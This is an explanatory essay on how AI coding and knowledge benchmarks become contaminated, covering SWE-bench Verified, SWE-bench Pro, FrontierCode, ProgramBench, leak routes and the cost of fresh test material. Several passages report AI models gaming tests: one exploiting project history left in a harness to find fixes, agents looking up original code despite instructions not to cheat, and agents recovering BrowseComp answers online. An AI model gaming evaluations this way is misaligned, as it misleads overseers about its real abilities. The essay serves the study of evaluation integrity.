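When somebody reports a bug in an open-source program, the report, the discussion and the corrected code usually all stay online in the program's repository, which holds its files and a history of every change. To make a repository test from these records, testers choose a bug that the developers have already fixed and give a model the bug report and the code as it stood just before the fix. After the model has edited the code, they run two groups of tests that it has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code, and the second checks that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

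The best-known test of this kind, SWE-bench, came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Many of the tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In 2024 it released 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies began to report scores on it when they launched new models.

When test questions are drawn from public repositories, the answers are online before the questions are written. Every later version of the program contains the fix, as do other people's copies, and the release notes often describe it. A model trained on a recent copy of Django, a toolkit for building websites, has in effect trained on the answers to the Django questions.

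### How OpenAI tested models for memory

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django, and decided to add it. Django had added the parameter in version 4.1.

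OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 was given the ID, the description, the developers' fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model remembered, and it could change its approach after each reply. Another model graded the replies for signs of memory. In the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks.

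The three examples that OpenAI published are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database "when username is None". It wrote the same two new lines as the real fix. A good programmer could guess most of that, although the fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the lines of code beneath it word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they were in the old code that a model can read during the test anyway. This shows that Claude had memorised part of the file, but not that it had seen the fix.
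- Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID. It gave details of the problem and the corrected code, down to the line numbers.

The Gemini example is very hard to explain without memory. But OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so nobody can work out from these examples how many points memory added to a score.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tests for memory differently, by asking models to name the file that contains a bug from the bug report alone. The highest accuracy was 76%. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, because a complaint about usernames in Django, for example, probably concerns one of a few files.

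### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, based on a bug report, was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

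These faults lower scores, whereas contamination raises them. The two can also interact. In the `edit_only` task, the description left out something the tests required, and GPT-5.2 supplied it from memory. An equally good programmer who didn't know the later version of Django would probably have failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, so it comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The other 362 tasks could also have faults, particularly tests too lax to catch a wrong solution.

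A model that passed every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its findings. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Morph, a company that sells access to AI models. If it attempted all 500 tasks, it failed 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that the engineers considered flawed. The model may have remembered the solutions or become good at guessing what the original developers wanted, or the engineers may have been too harsh. In any case, a rise from 85% to 95% on this test is poor evidence that a model has become better at fixing software.

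### Adding new bugs

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live address this problem by continually collecting new bugs, as LiveCodeBench does with contest problems. Getting an old version of somebody else's program and its tests to run is slow, and people did much of that work by hand for SWE-bench. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes how the newer projects use AI agents to collect bug reports and set up the programs, which makes regular updates practical.

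A model should have no memory of a fix that is newer than its training cutoff, but if the bug is in a famous project such as Django, the model may still know most of the surrounding code and how the project's developers like to solve problems. Using that knowledge seems legitimate, since it helps anyone who works on Django. But it is much less useful on a company's private code, so a high score on new bugs in famous projects could mislead the company about how well the model would do there.

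Automatic collection also makes bad tests more likely. Bad tests got into SWE-bench Verified even though three engineers reviewed each task, and an automated system would have to filter them out more reliably with far less human review.

### SWE-bench Pro and private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. It includes 731 public tasks, 858 unpublished tasks from other open-source projects, and 276 tasks from 18 codebases that the company Scale AI bought from startups. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, and the average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

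For the open-source tasks, Deng and colleagues chose projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This protection is weak because the code is still on the public web. OpenAI ran its probes on the public tasks and found some memorisation, although the cases were much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

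The startups' code gives much better protection, and models score lower on it. The first four rows below come from Morph's copy of Scale's results from September 2026, and the others come from Deng and colleagues. The margins are approximate 95% intervals for the drops in score.

| Model | Public code | Private code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
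| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |

Some published comparisons show much larger falls because they compare scores from runs with different limits. Morph compares GPT-5's public score of 41.8% with a private score of 14.9%. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that most public runs had no spending limit and allowed 250 turns (a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result), while others had a spending limit and stopped after 50. The private score seems to come from one of the shorter runs. GPT-5 scored about 23% in the matching public run, so the fall was about 8 points rather than 27.

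There is no comparison group to show whether memory explains the remaining falls. Startup code may be harder to work with, since it often has fewer comments and less documentation than a well-known open-source project. If that were the whole explanation, models of similar ability should lose similar amounts. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which might mean that it had relied more on familiarity with the public projects. But that difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error, and these are the largest and smallest falls among the four newer models, so chance could easily have produced much of it.

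The 858 unpublished tasks from open-source repositories could show whether developers had tuned their models to the 731 public tasks. They would not reliably separate understanding from recall either, because models may have trained on those repositories too.

Some models could also look up the answer during the test. Morph describes a fault in mini-swe-agent, the harness used for the first four rows of the table. The test machines contained each project's full history, including the later fix, and the harness did not hide it. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report six days later, but Scale has not published which version it used for its scores. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, changed the official test setup so that the model could not find the answers in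 the history.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated check flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken.

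Again, many tests required details that the task had not specified. Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving the model a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would use. These additions helped a lot, since GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% without them, but evidently not enough. OpenAI also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks.

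The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 66%, so a score of 80.3% would include at least 105 passes on broken tasks. Lax tests could account for up to about 69 of those, and the rest would have to come from memory or good guesses about what the tests required.

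AI companies still quote the test. Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic obtained with its own harness. Morph also reports that Scale released a second version in September 2026, with 642 checked public tasks. That is only 89 fewer than before, so Scale must have repaired or replaced many tasks, or disagreed with OpenAI about which were broken. Keeping the startups' code private does not make the tests fair, and those tasks may have similar faults because Deng and colleagues built them by much the same method.

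### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers of open-source projects to write the tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 repositories. Each task took its author more than 40 hours. The maintainers had to try to pass their own test with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution unlike the standard one and check that it passed.

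A model has to produce a change that the maintainer would accept into the project, which is a higher standard than passing tests. In one task, the model had to write a function that prints warnings and make the program use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and an older method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function, only the first line will change, so the maintainer counted this as a failure. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score for quality.

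The second version, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter requirements. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. These scores are a poor measure of how often a model can make a program work, because some of the rejected solutions would have run.

The models had been much closer together on version 1.1, where Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. The most likely reason the gap widened is that the standard solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, and weaker models do poorly on larger tasks. Some developers may also have trained their models on tasks similar to those in version 1.1.

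Cognition protects FrontierCode by keeping the tasks private. Lu and colleagues say they have no current plans to release them, though they offer to test other companies' models. This keeps the instructions and grading rules out of training data, but not the code, which is open source. Many of the standard solutions also began as changes that the projects had already published. Cognition's reviewers often found small mistakes in those changes. In the new version, the standard solution differs from the published change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version.

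Although FrontierCode is a private test, it uses public code, so a model that remembered the published change would have a head start, particularly in the 20% of tasks where that change is the standard solution. Comparing scores on changes published before and after a model's training cutoff would show how much this matters.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the model no code. For each of 200 open-source programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, the model gets the user instructions and a working copy that it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that behaves in the same way, in any programming language and without internet access. Hidden tests, 770 for a typical program, then compare the two programs' behaviour, and the model solves the task only if its version passes them all.

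Yang and colleagues tested nine models in spring 2026, and none solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

The code for all 200 programs is public, so models have probably trained on much of it. Ofir Press (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, replies that initial scores close to zero show that models don't memorise the answers. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces 50 new tasks of the same kind with more carefully checked tests, suggests why they might not. Models see source code in training, but in the test they see how a program behaves and have to work back to code that would produce that behaviour. Vetto compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. A model could therefore have trained on every line of SQLite and still be unable to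 reproduce it in the test.

Vetto's argument is plausible, but the low scores support it less than Press suggests. A model with a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently, would pass all 770 only about 2% of the time. So it could remember most of a program and still score zero. The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* claims that the benchmark can't be passed as designed. Yang and colleagues had checked for one version of this problem and found no tests that used options missing from the program's documentation.

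Some models also stopped early. GPT-5.4 typically submitted its program after 17 commands, although it was allowed 1,000 steps. A low score from such a short attempt gives little evidence of what the model has memorized.

SWE-bench is a reason for caution. Press makes the same argument about it, and early models did badly there too, but by 2026 OpenAI could get every model it probed to reproduce fixes from the benchmark. Near-zero early scores suggest that the first models had not memorised the answers, but they don't guarantee the same for later models.

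Yang and colleagues tested for memory more directly by requiring models to use a different programming language from the original. A model that was copying remembered code should then do worse. The two Claude Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 points and the others hardly changed. This is evidence against copying as a general explanation, but it isn't decisive, because models can translate remembered code and had already chosen a different language in half of the ordinary runs.

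The programs that the models wrote are better evidence. Yang and colleagues examined those that passed at least 75% of the tests. The typical one had 1,173 lines of code in three files, whereas the original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The models also wrote far fewer functions. A model reproducing the original from memory would not normally rearrange it so thoroughly, though the model could still have remembered useful pieces, such as an algorithm or the exact wording of an error message.

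When Yang and colleagues gave four of the models internet access, three often looked up the original code despite instructions not to cheat. AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of their attempts, though the judges frequently disagreed. This fits Vetto's view, since a model that could recite the code would have less reason to look for it. But a model that partly remembered the code might also look it up, as people often do.

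So Vetto is probably right that these models could not reproduce whole programs from memory, but it is less clear how much partial memory helped. To find out, testers could give a model only a program's name and documentation, without letting it run the original, and score what it writes. They could also change the original in small ways, for example by making a familiar tool sort its results in an unusual order. A model that worked from the altered program would copy the change, while one that relied on memory would tend to write the usual version.

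## How does fresh material leak, and how long does it last?

The bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public before anyone wrote the test. A commissioned question starts out private but may leak. If a chemist writes one for a test that the organisers plan to keep secret, several people and companies will still handle it before and after the test, and any of them could let it into a model's training data or onto a web page that a model can open.

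### Drafting and trial runs

The chemist might ask a chatbot to tidy the wording or check the answer. The company that runs the chatbot then has both the question and the answer, and whether it trains on them depends on the account's settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the model's training data includes data from users who opted in. A chemist who opted in a year ago may well have forgotten doing so.

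Next, the organisers try the question on a few models to see whether it is too easy, which sends it to more companies. Researchers exposed existing benchmarks in the same way when ChatGPT was new. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers for *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) and estimated that researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks in roughly a year. They based the estimate on OpenAI's data policy at the time, so it counts the items the company could have trained on, which may be many more than it did.

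Running a model on a test normally sends out only the questions, but marking its replies can reveal the answers too. The standard marking programs for Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) ask a language model to compare each reply with the correct answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) used these programs with OpenAI models as the markers. This did no harm because the tests were public, but organisers who marked a private test this way would be sending OpenAI the correct answers.

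A zero-retention agreement, such as the one First Proof required, prevents later training on drafts, trial runs and marking if the company honours it, but outsiders can't check that. It also doesn't stop a colleague from pasting the question into an ordinary chatbot. Organisers can avoid sending the material to a company by running a downloadable model on their own computers, but they usually want to test closed models as well.

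### When a developer owns the test

A company may have paid for the test used on its own model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problems, and the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

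Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch has since said it should have been more open with them.

In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch described OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems as "a verbal agreement". One reader urged Epoch to get it in writing, and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. Even if OpenAI has kept its promise, access to the problems could still help it. Without training on FrontierMath itself, OpenAI could choose the model version that does best on the problems, or pay mathematicians to write practice problems on the same topics.

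The 50 held-out problems provide a partial check. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other 250, and the two sets were equally hard, access to the solutions would be a likely explanation. For a model scoring around 60%, though, the difference between its scores on the two sets would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The check could reveal large-scale memorisation of the solutions, but would probably miss an advantage of five points.

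Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, more than 18 months after announcing the benchmark. Public tests have plenty of errors too, but anyone can look for them.

### Copies on the web

Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, online in exact or nearly exact form. They also found that, within a benchmark, models tended to score higher on the questions that were online. This alone doesn't prove the copies helped, because those questions might be easier for other reasons.

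How much of a test ends up in a model's training data also depends on which web pages its developer collects. *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches successive crawls of the web for test questions. In six crawls from 2025, it flagged between 2.7% and 9.4% of the entries in AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and the share did not rise steadily over time. A developer who combines several crawls will probably collect more of the test than any single crawl contains.

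A login page keeps out some crawlers. Anthropic says its crawler does not open pages that require a password or sign-in. But people who have access can post copies elsewhere, and Han and colleagues found open copies of Humanity's Last Exam that other users had uploaded.

Transcripts of test runs are another source of copies of the questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, recommend publishing agents' searches so that others can check them for leaks. They put their own results on GitHub, one of the sites they treat as a warning sign when it appears in an agent's search results. Han and colleagues also released full logs, but blacked out the reasoning and answer in an example they printed. Outsiders need transcripts to check a result, so a sensible compromise would be to show the transcripts to a few auditors and publish them once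 the questions are no longer in use.

Many benchmarks include a canary string, a long random code in each file. Developers can search their training data for this code and delete any file that contains it. If a model can recite the code, it has probably trained on one of the files. But the method relies on developers to do the search, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the code.

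Encrypting the answers keeps them out of ordinary searches and makes accidental training on them much less likely. It does not protect questions left in plain text. Anyone running the test needs the key, so encryption gives less protection as the organisers share the test more widely.

### A model trained on reworded questions

In July 2026, outsiders discovered that Soofi S, a German–English model, had trained on reworded questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the team meant to train the model on reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests and leave out the questions used for scoring. But GPQA has no practice questions, and its only set is labelled "train" by default, so the team's program treated the entire test as practice material.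 Reworded versions in English and German then went into a dataset that made up about 0.05% of the material for the second main phase of training.

During that phase, the model's score on the 198-question GPQA Diamond subset rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The team was tracking the scores but saw nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores were also going up. The model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

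Droste and colleagues do not estimate how much of the rise came from the leak, but comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a rough idea. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally beat Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. It leads by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and by an average of 0.6 on the English tests other than GPQA. The leak may therefore have added eight or nine points. This figure is uncertain because the two models had different training data and, with 198 questions, the 9.6-point lead alone has a margin of error of nearly ten points.

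People could find the GPQA questions because the consortium had published the dataset, which most commercial developers don't. The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model it had compared. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also ran a separate evaluation on test data it had withheld from training, and reported that this confirmed the overall results. That is reassuring, though Ellamind helped to build the model.

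The team now checks each dataset's original publication to see which part is meant for training. This should prevent the same mistake. It also searches the final training data for runs of words that appear in its tests, but that search could easily miss the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues describe. They found equivalents of more than three-quarters of a set of Codeforces problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. In their experiments, training on such material raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points.

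Anthropic made a similar correction about ARC-AGI-1, a test in which models work out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares. It first said that the only puzzles from the test that it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 were the public practice ones. In an update to its *System Card* (2025), the company said that it had also trained the model on the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on those puzzles with scores from a "semi-private" set that it had not used in training. Because that set was unpublished, Anthropic still had a usable score to report, although training on the public puzzles had given the model practice at the same type of question.

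### Finding the answer during the test

Han and colleagues studied how often models find the answers online during a test by examining the pages that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one example, an agent compared its answer with the one in the dataset and chose the dataset's answer.

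The exposed questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Because these questions are a small share of the test, the effect on the overall score would be half a point at most. That could change the order of two closely matched models, but it can't explain why the most thorough agent's score roughly tripled when it could search the web.

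Han and colleagues also tried limiting the agents to pages from before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that some of the useful pages were newer than the tests. Some of these pages may have contained copied answers, and others new information. The filter relies on the dates web pages provide, so it could miss a newer page that has no date.

Wang and colleagues looked for leaks in six medical tests, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. For nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, an older test, the agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer. Web access raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3%, and it correctly answered more than 95% of the leaked questions. If those questions were otherwise of average difficulty, copying could account for about six points of the 15-point gain.

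How often answers leak depends heavily on the agent. On MedQA, another medical test, Tongyi opened pages with the answer for about 3% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 of the questions, it visited such pages for 60. Han and colleagues had found that Gemini almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face, but medical questions and their answers also appear on revision sites and forums. Blocking only the well-known dataset sites would therefore miss many leaks.

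Wang and colleagues say that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence is weak. The figure appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent Tongyi scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 for which its search results included no suspicious sites. These 77 may have been harder than the rest, and with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance. Tongyi opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so direct copying could have added two points at most.

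Testing without internet access prevents all of this, but it also rules out testing how well a model searches the web, which many people want to measure. BrowseComp, for example, is OpenAI's test of whether an agent can find obscure facts online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised this test and recovered answers to it. After improving its checks, the company flagged 11 problems that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic flagged three more cases and marked them as wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

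These corrections are tiny, but they show that a capable agent may not work only on the question as written, and that an answer isn't safe just because it is hard to find. Organisers need to check what the agent did as well as what it answered. Anthropic's original checks had missed these cases.

Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments. Organisers could, for example, give agents a fixed collection of web pages and remove any copies of the test beforehand. The organisers would still have to find the copies, and searching a fixed collection may be easier than searching the live web.

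### How long a question lasts

How long a published question stays fresh depends on the model and on whether it can search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but its public web data ended in May 2025. A question that first appeared online in June 2025 was not in that data, so it would still have been a reasonable test for the model eight months later without web access. With web access, the question could stop being fresh as soon as a search engine found the answer.

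An unpublished question can last much longer, but each test run on a company's servers gives that company another chance to keep it. The safest approach is to use a question once, on every model at the same time, and then retire it. Leaks after the test do no harm, and the organisers can publish everything for others to check. The approach doesn't prevent leaks during drafting or trial runs. It also makes progress harder to measure, because next year's models will face different questions, which may be easier or harder.

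To measure progress, organisers can reuse some questions and replace the rest in each round. If a new model does much better than earlier models on the reused questions but no better on the new ones, the reused questions have probably leaked.

### Do private tests last longer?

Even a test that never leaks can lose its value through saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, 56 public and four private. They found no statistically meaningful difference between the two groups and concluded that keeping a test private does not by itself prevent saturation.

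For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divided it by the standard error of that gap to get R. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly different. A benchmark counted as saturated if its index was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

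This is weak evidence about privacy because the study had only four private benchmarks. If privacy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four were among the 29 saturated ones, so even that result would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The study also compared benchmarks at one point in time, so it did not directly measure how fast each kind saturates.

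The index also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If a test has 400 questions and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their method treats it as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.84, which counts as saturated. With all 400 questions, the index is 0.03. When they used the full number on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% remained in the same one of the five saturation bands.

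A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with size comes partly from how the saturation index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index for the same gap in scores. The link with age is modest. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant on its own. Tests written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of a similar age.

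### Leaks or real ability?

If private tests do saturate about as fast as public ones, their questions may be leaking, or most of the rise in scores on both may reflect real ability. Akhtar and colleagues favour a third explanation, task contamination from years of work on a fixed style of test.

After scores on a private test rise, its organisers could write a second set of questions that matches the first and keep it off every company's servers until the day of the test. Lower scores on the new set would suggest that the first set had leaked. If scores stay the same, the models have either learned the skill or practised the format. To find out which, the organisers could test the same skill in a different form, for example by asking for a full proof instead of a number. The new form may be harder, so they would also need to measure how much it lowers the scores of people who can do the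 original task.

Comparing different companies' models would also help detect a leak. If OpenAI's models alone had improved on the FrontierMath problems whose solutions the company can see, and they did no better than rival models on new mathematics, a leak would be the likely explanation. If several companies' models improved at about the same rate, OpenAI's access could explain only a small part of the rise.

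GPT-6 Astra's results on First Proof and the leading models' scores on GSM1k suggest that the strongest models' large gains mostly reflect real ability. But Soofi S may have gained eight or nine points from very little leaked material, so a leak could explain a lead of that size on a single test.

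## What does fresh material cost, and who can supply it?

Organisers can avoid most leaks by writing new questions for every round of testing, but somebody has to pay people to write and check the questions and, if the test needs a human score for comparison, to answer them. Running each model and grading its answers also costs money. The costs of these steps can differ greatly within a single test.

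### Novels and proofs

NoCha, the test of true and false claims about recent novels, cost $3,330 to make. Karpinska and colleagues paid readers $3 to $5 for each pair of claims. Readers usually wrote six to ten pairs an hour, so they earned roughly $18 to $30 an hour, and the 1,001 pairs cost about $2,800. The team spent another $285 on people who judged 152 of the claims, and used their judgments both to check the labels and to calculate the human score. The last $242 was spent on finding out how much of the book a person needs in order to judge a pair.

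NoCha cost little because the team chose people who had already read the books. At 250 words a minute, an average NoCha novel takes about six and a half hours to read. Paying one reader for each of the 67 books at the same hourly rates would have added about $8,000 to $13,000. Anyone testing a model on a novel in its first week on sale would probably have to pay for reading time, because few people will have finished the book.

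Running six commercial models cost about $8,000, more than twice as much as making the test. The testers had to send the whole novel with every claim, which cost roughly a dollar each time. Grading cost almost nothing, since a program can compare the model's answer of "true" or "false" with the label.

Grading is the expensive part of First Proof, the test that uses unpublished research mathematics. According to First Proof, running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems in October cost $36, and running ProofCouncil, the best harness, cost $1,888. In June, OpenAI's model cost $117 and ProofCouncil cost $3,200. The October entrant built on an open-weight model cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

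Thirty specialists met for two days to grade the October solutions, a total of 60 working days, or 12 for each of the five systems. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues gave each of their 30 referees "modest research funding". If a specialist's day is worth $800, GPT-6 Astra's share of the October grading would be worth $9,600, over 250 times the cost of running it.

The problems themselves cost the organisers almost nothing, because the contributors had already solved them during their own research. Two mathematicians had spent four or five months solving one of the June problems, and paying for that much work on each of ten problems would be too expensive for any test. The organisers did ask another specialist to check each human solution before the June test, and some contributors then revised theirs.

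In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, at an extra cost of about $930 each. That is cheap compared with weeks of a mathematician's time, but few doctoral students could afford it for every lemma. First Proof warns that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

### Coding tasks

New software tasks cost far more to write. Nick Heiner, an engineer at Surge AI, estimated in August 2026 that a good set of tasks for coding agents costs nearly $15 million, according to *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. He assumed 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours, and engineers who cost $500,000 a year. He also expected about a third of the tasks to need replacing every year, at a cost of around $5 million.

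Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it benefits if buyers believe that good tasks are expensive. The hours are plausible, though, since the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task. The pay is more doubtful, because $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, is far more than most software engineers earn. At that rate, the 150 tasks in FrontierCode's first version would have cost at least $1.5 million.

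Heiner's estimate doesn't appear to include a human score. If a typical task took an engineer ten hours to solve, one attempt at each of the 1,000 would cost another $2.5 million. A smaller set would be cheaper but would give a less precise score. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. For a model that scores 50%, the margin is about 6 points either way with 250 tasks and about 3 with 1,000.

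### The cost per model

Organisers pay for writing, checking and human scores once, but they pay for running and grading again with every model. If grading includes the cost of running the model, then

cost per model = (making cost / number of models tested before the set goes stale) + grading cost per model

Suppose a test set costs $60,000 to make and $10,000 to grade for each model. If the set goes stale after two models, testing costs $40,000 per model ($30,000 + $10,000). If it lasts for ten, testing costs $16,000 per model ($6,000 + $10,000). Grading keeps the cost above $10,000 per model however long the set lasts, so after the first few models the organisers would save more by finding a cheaper way to grade than by making the set last longer.

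Each extra model tested on a set lowers the average cost per model, which gives organisers a reason to keep using the set after they begin to suspect a leak. Testing ten models on the same day would save as much with less risk of a leak, but the organisers would need enough graders to handle ten sets of answers at once, and a developer who released a model the following month would miss the test.

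### Questions written by programs

A cheaper approach is to have language models write questions from new documents. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects news articles from the previous 24 hours and has GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4.1 then reviews the questions, and the program discards any that GPT-4.1 flags as unclear. For one day's 2,350 questions, the writing cost $2.48 and the review $1.73.

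| Test | Items | Cost of making them | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKBench, one day's set | 2,350 questions | $4.21 | 0.2 cents |
| NoCha | 1,001 pairs of claims | $3,330 | $3.33 |
| Coding tasks, Heiner's estimate | 1,000 tasks | About $15 million | About $15,000 |

At OKBench's price, it hardly matters how soon the questions go stale, because testers can make a new set for every model.

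The main drawback is that the questions lack depth. A typical OKBench question asks for one fact from one article, such as which hospital admitted Pope Francis in February 2025. That is a reasonable test of whether a model can find a fact in a text, but it doesn't test deeper reading. Some of the facts also aren't new. One question asks when the Pope had part of a lung removed, and a model could know the answer, 1957, without having seen the article. Such questions are presumably a minority, since Li and colleagues report a large drop in scores when models face new knowledge.

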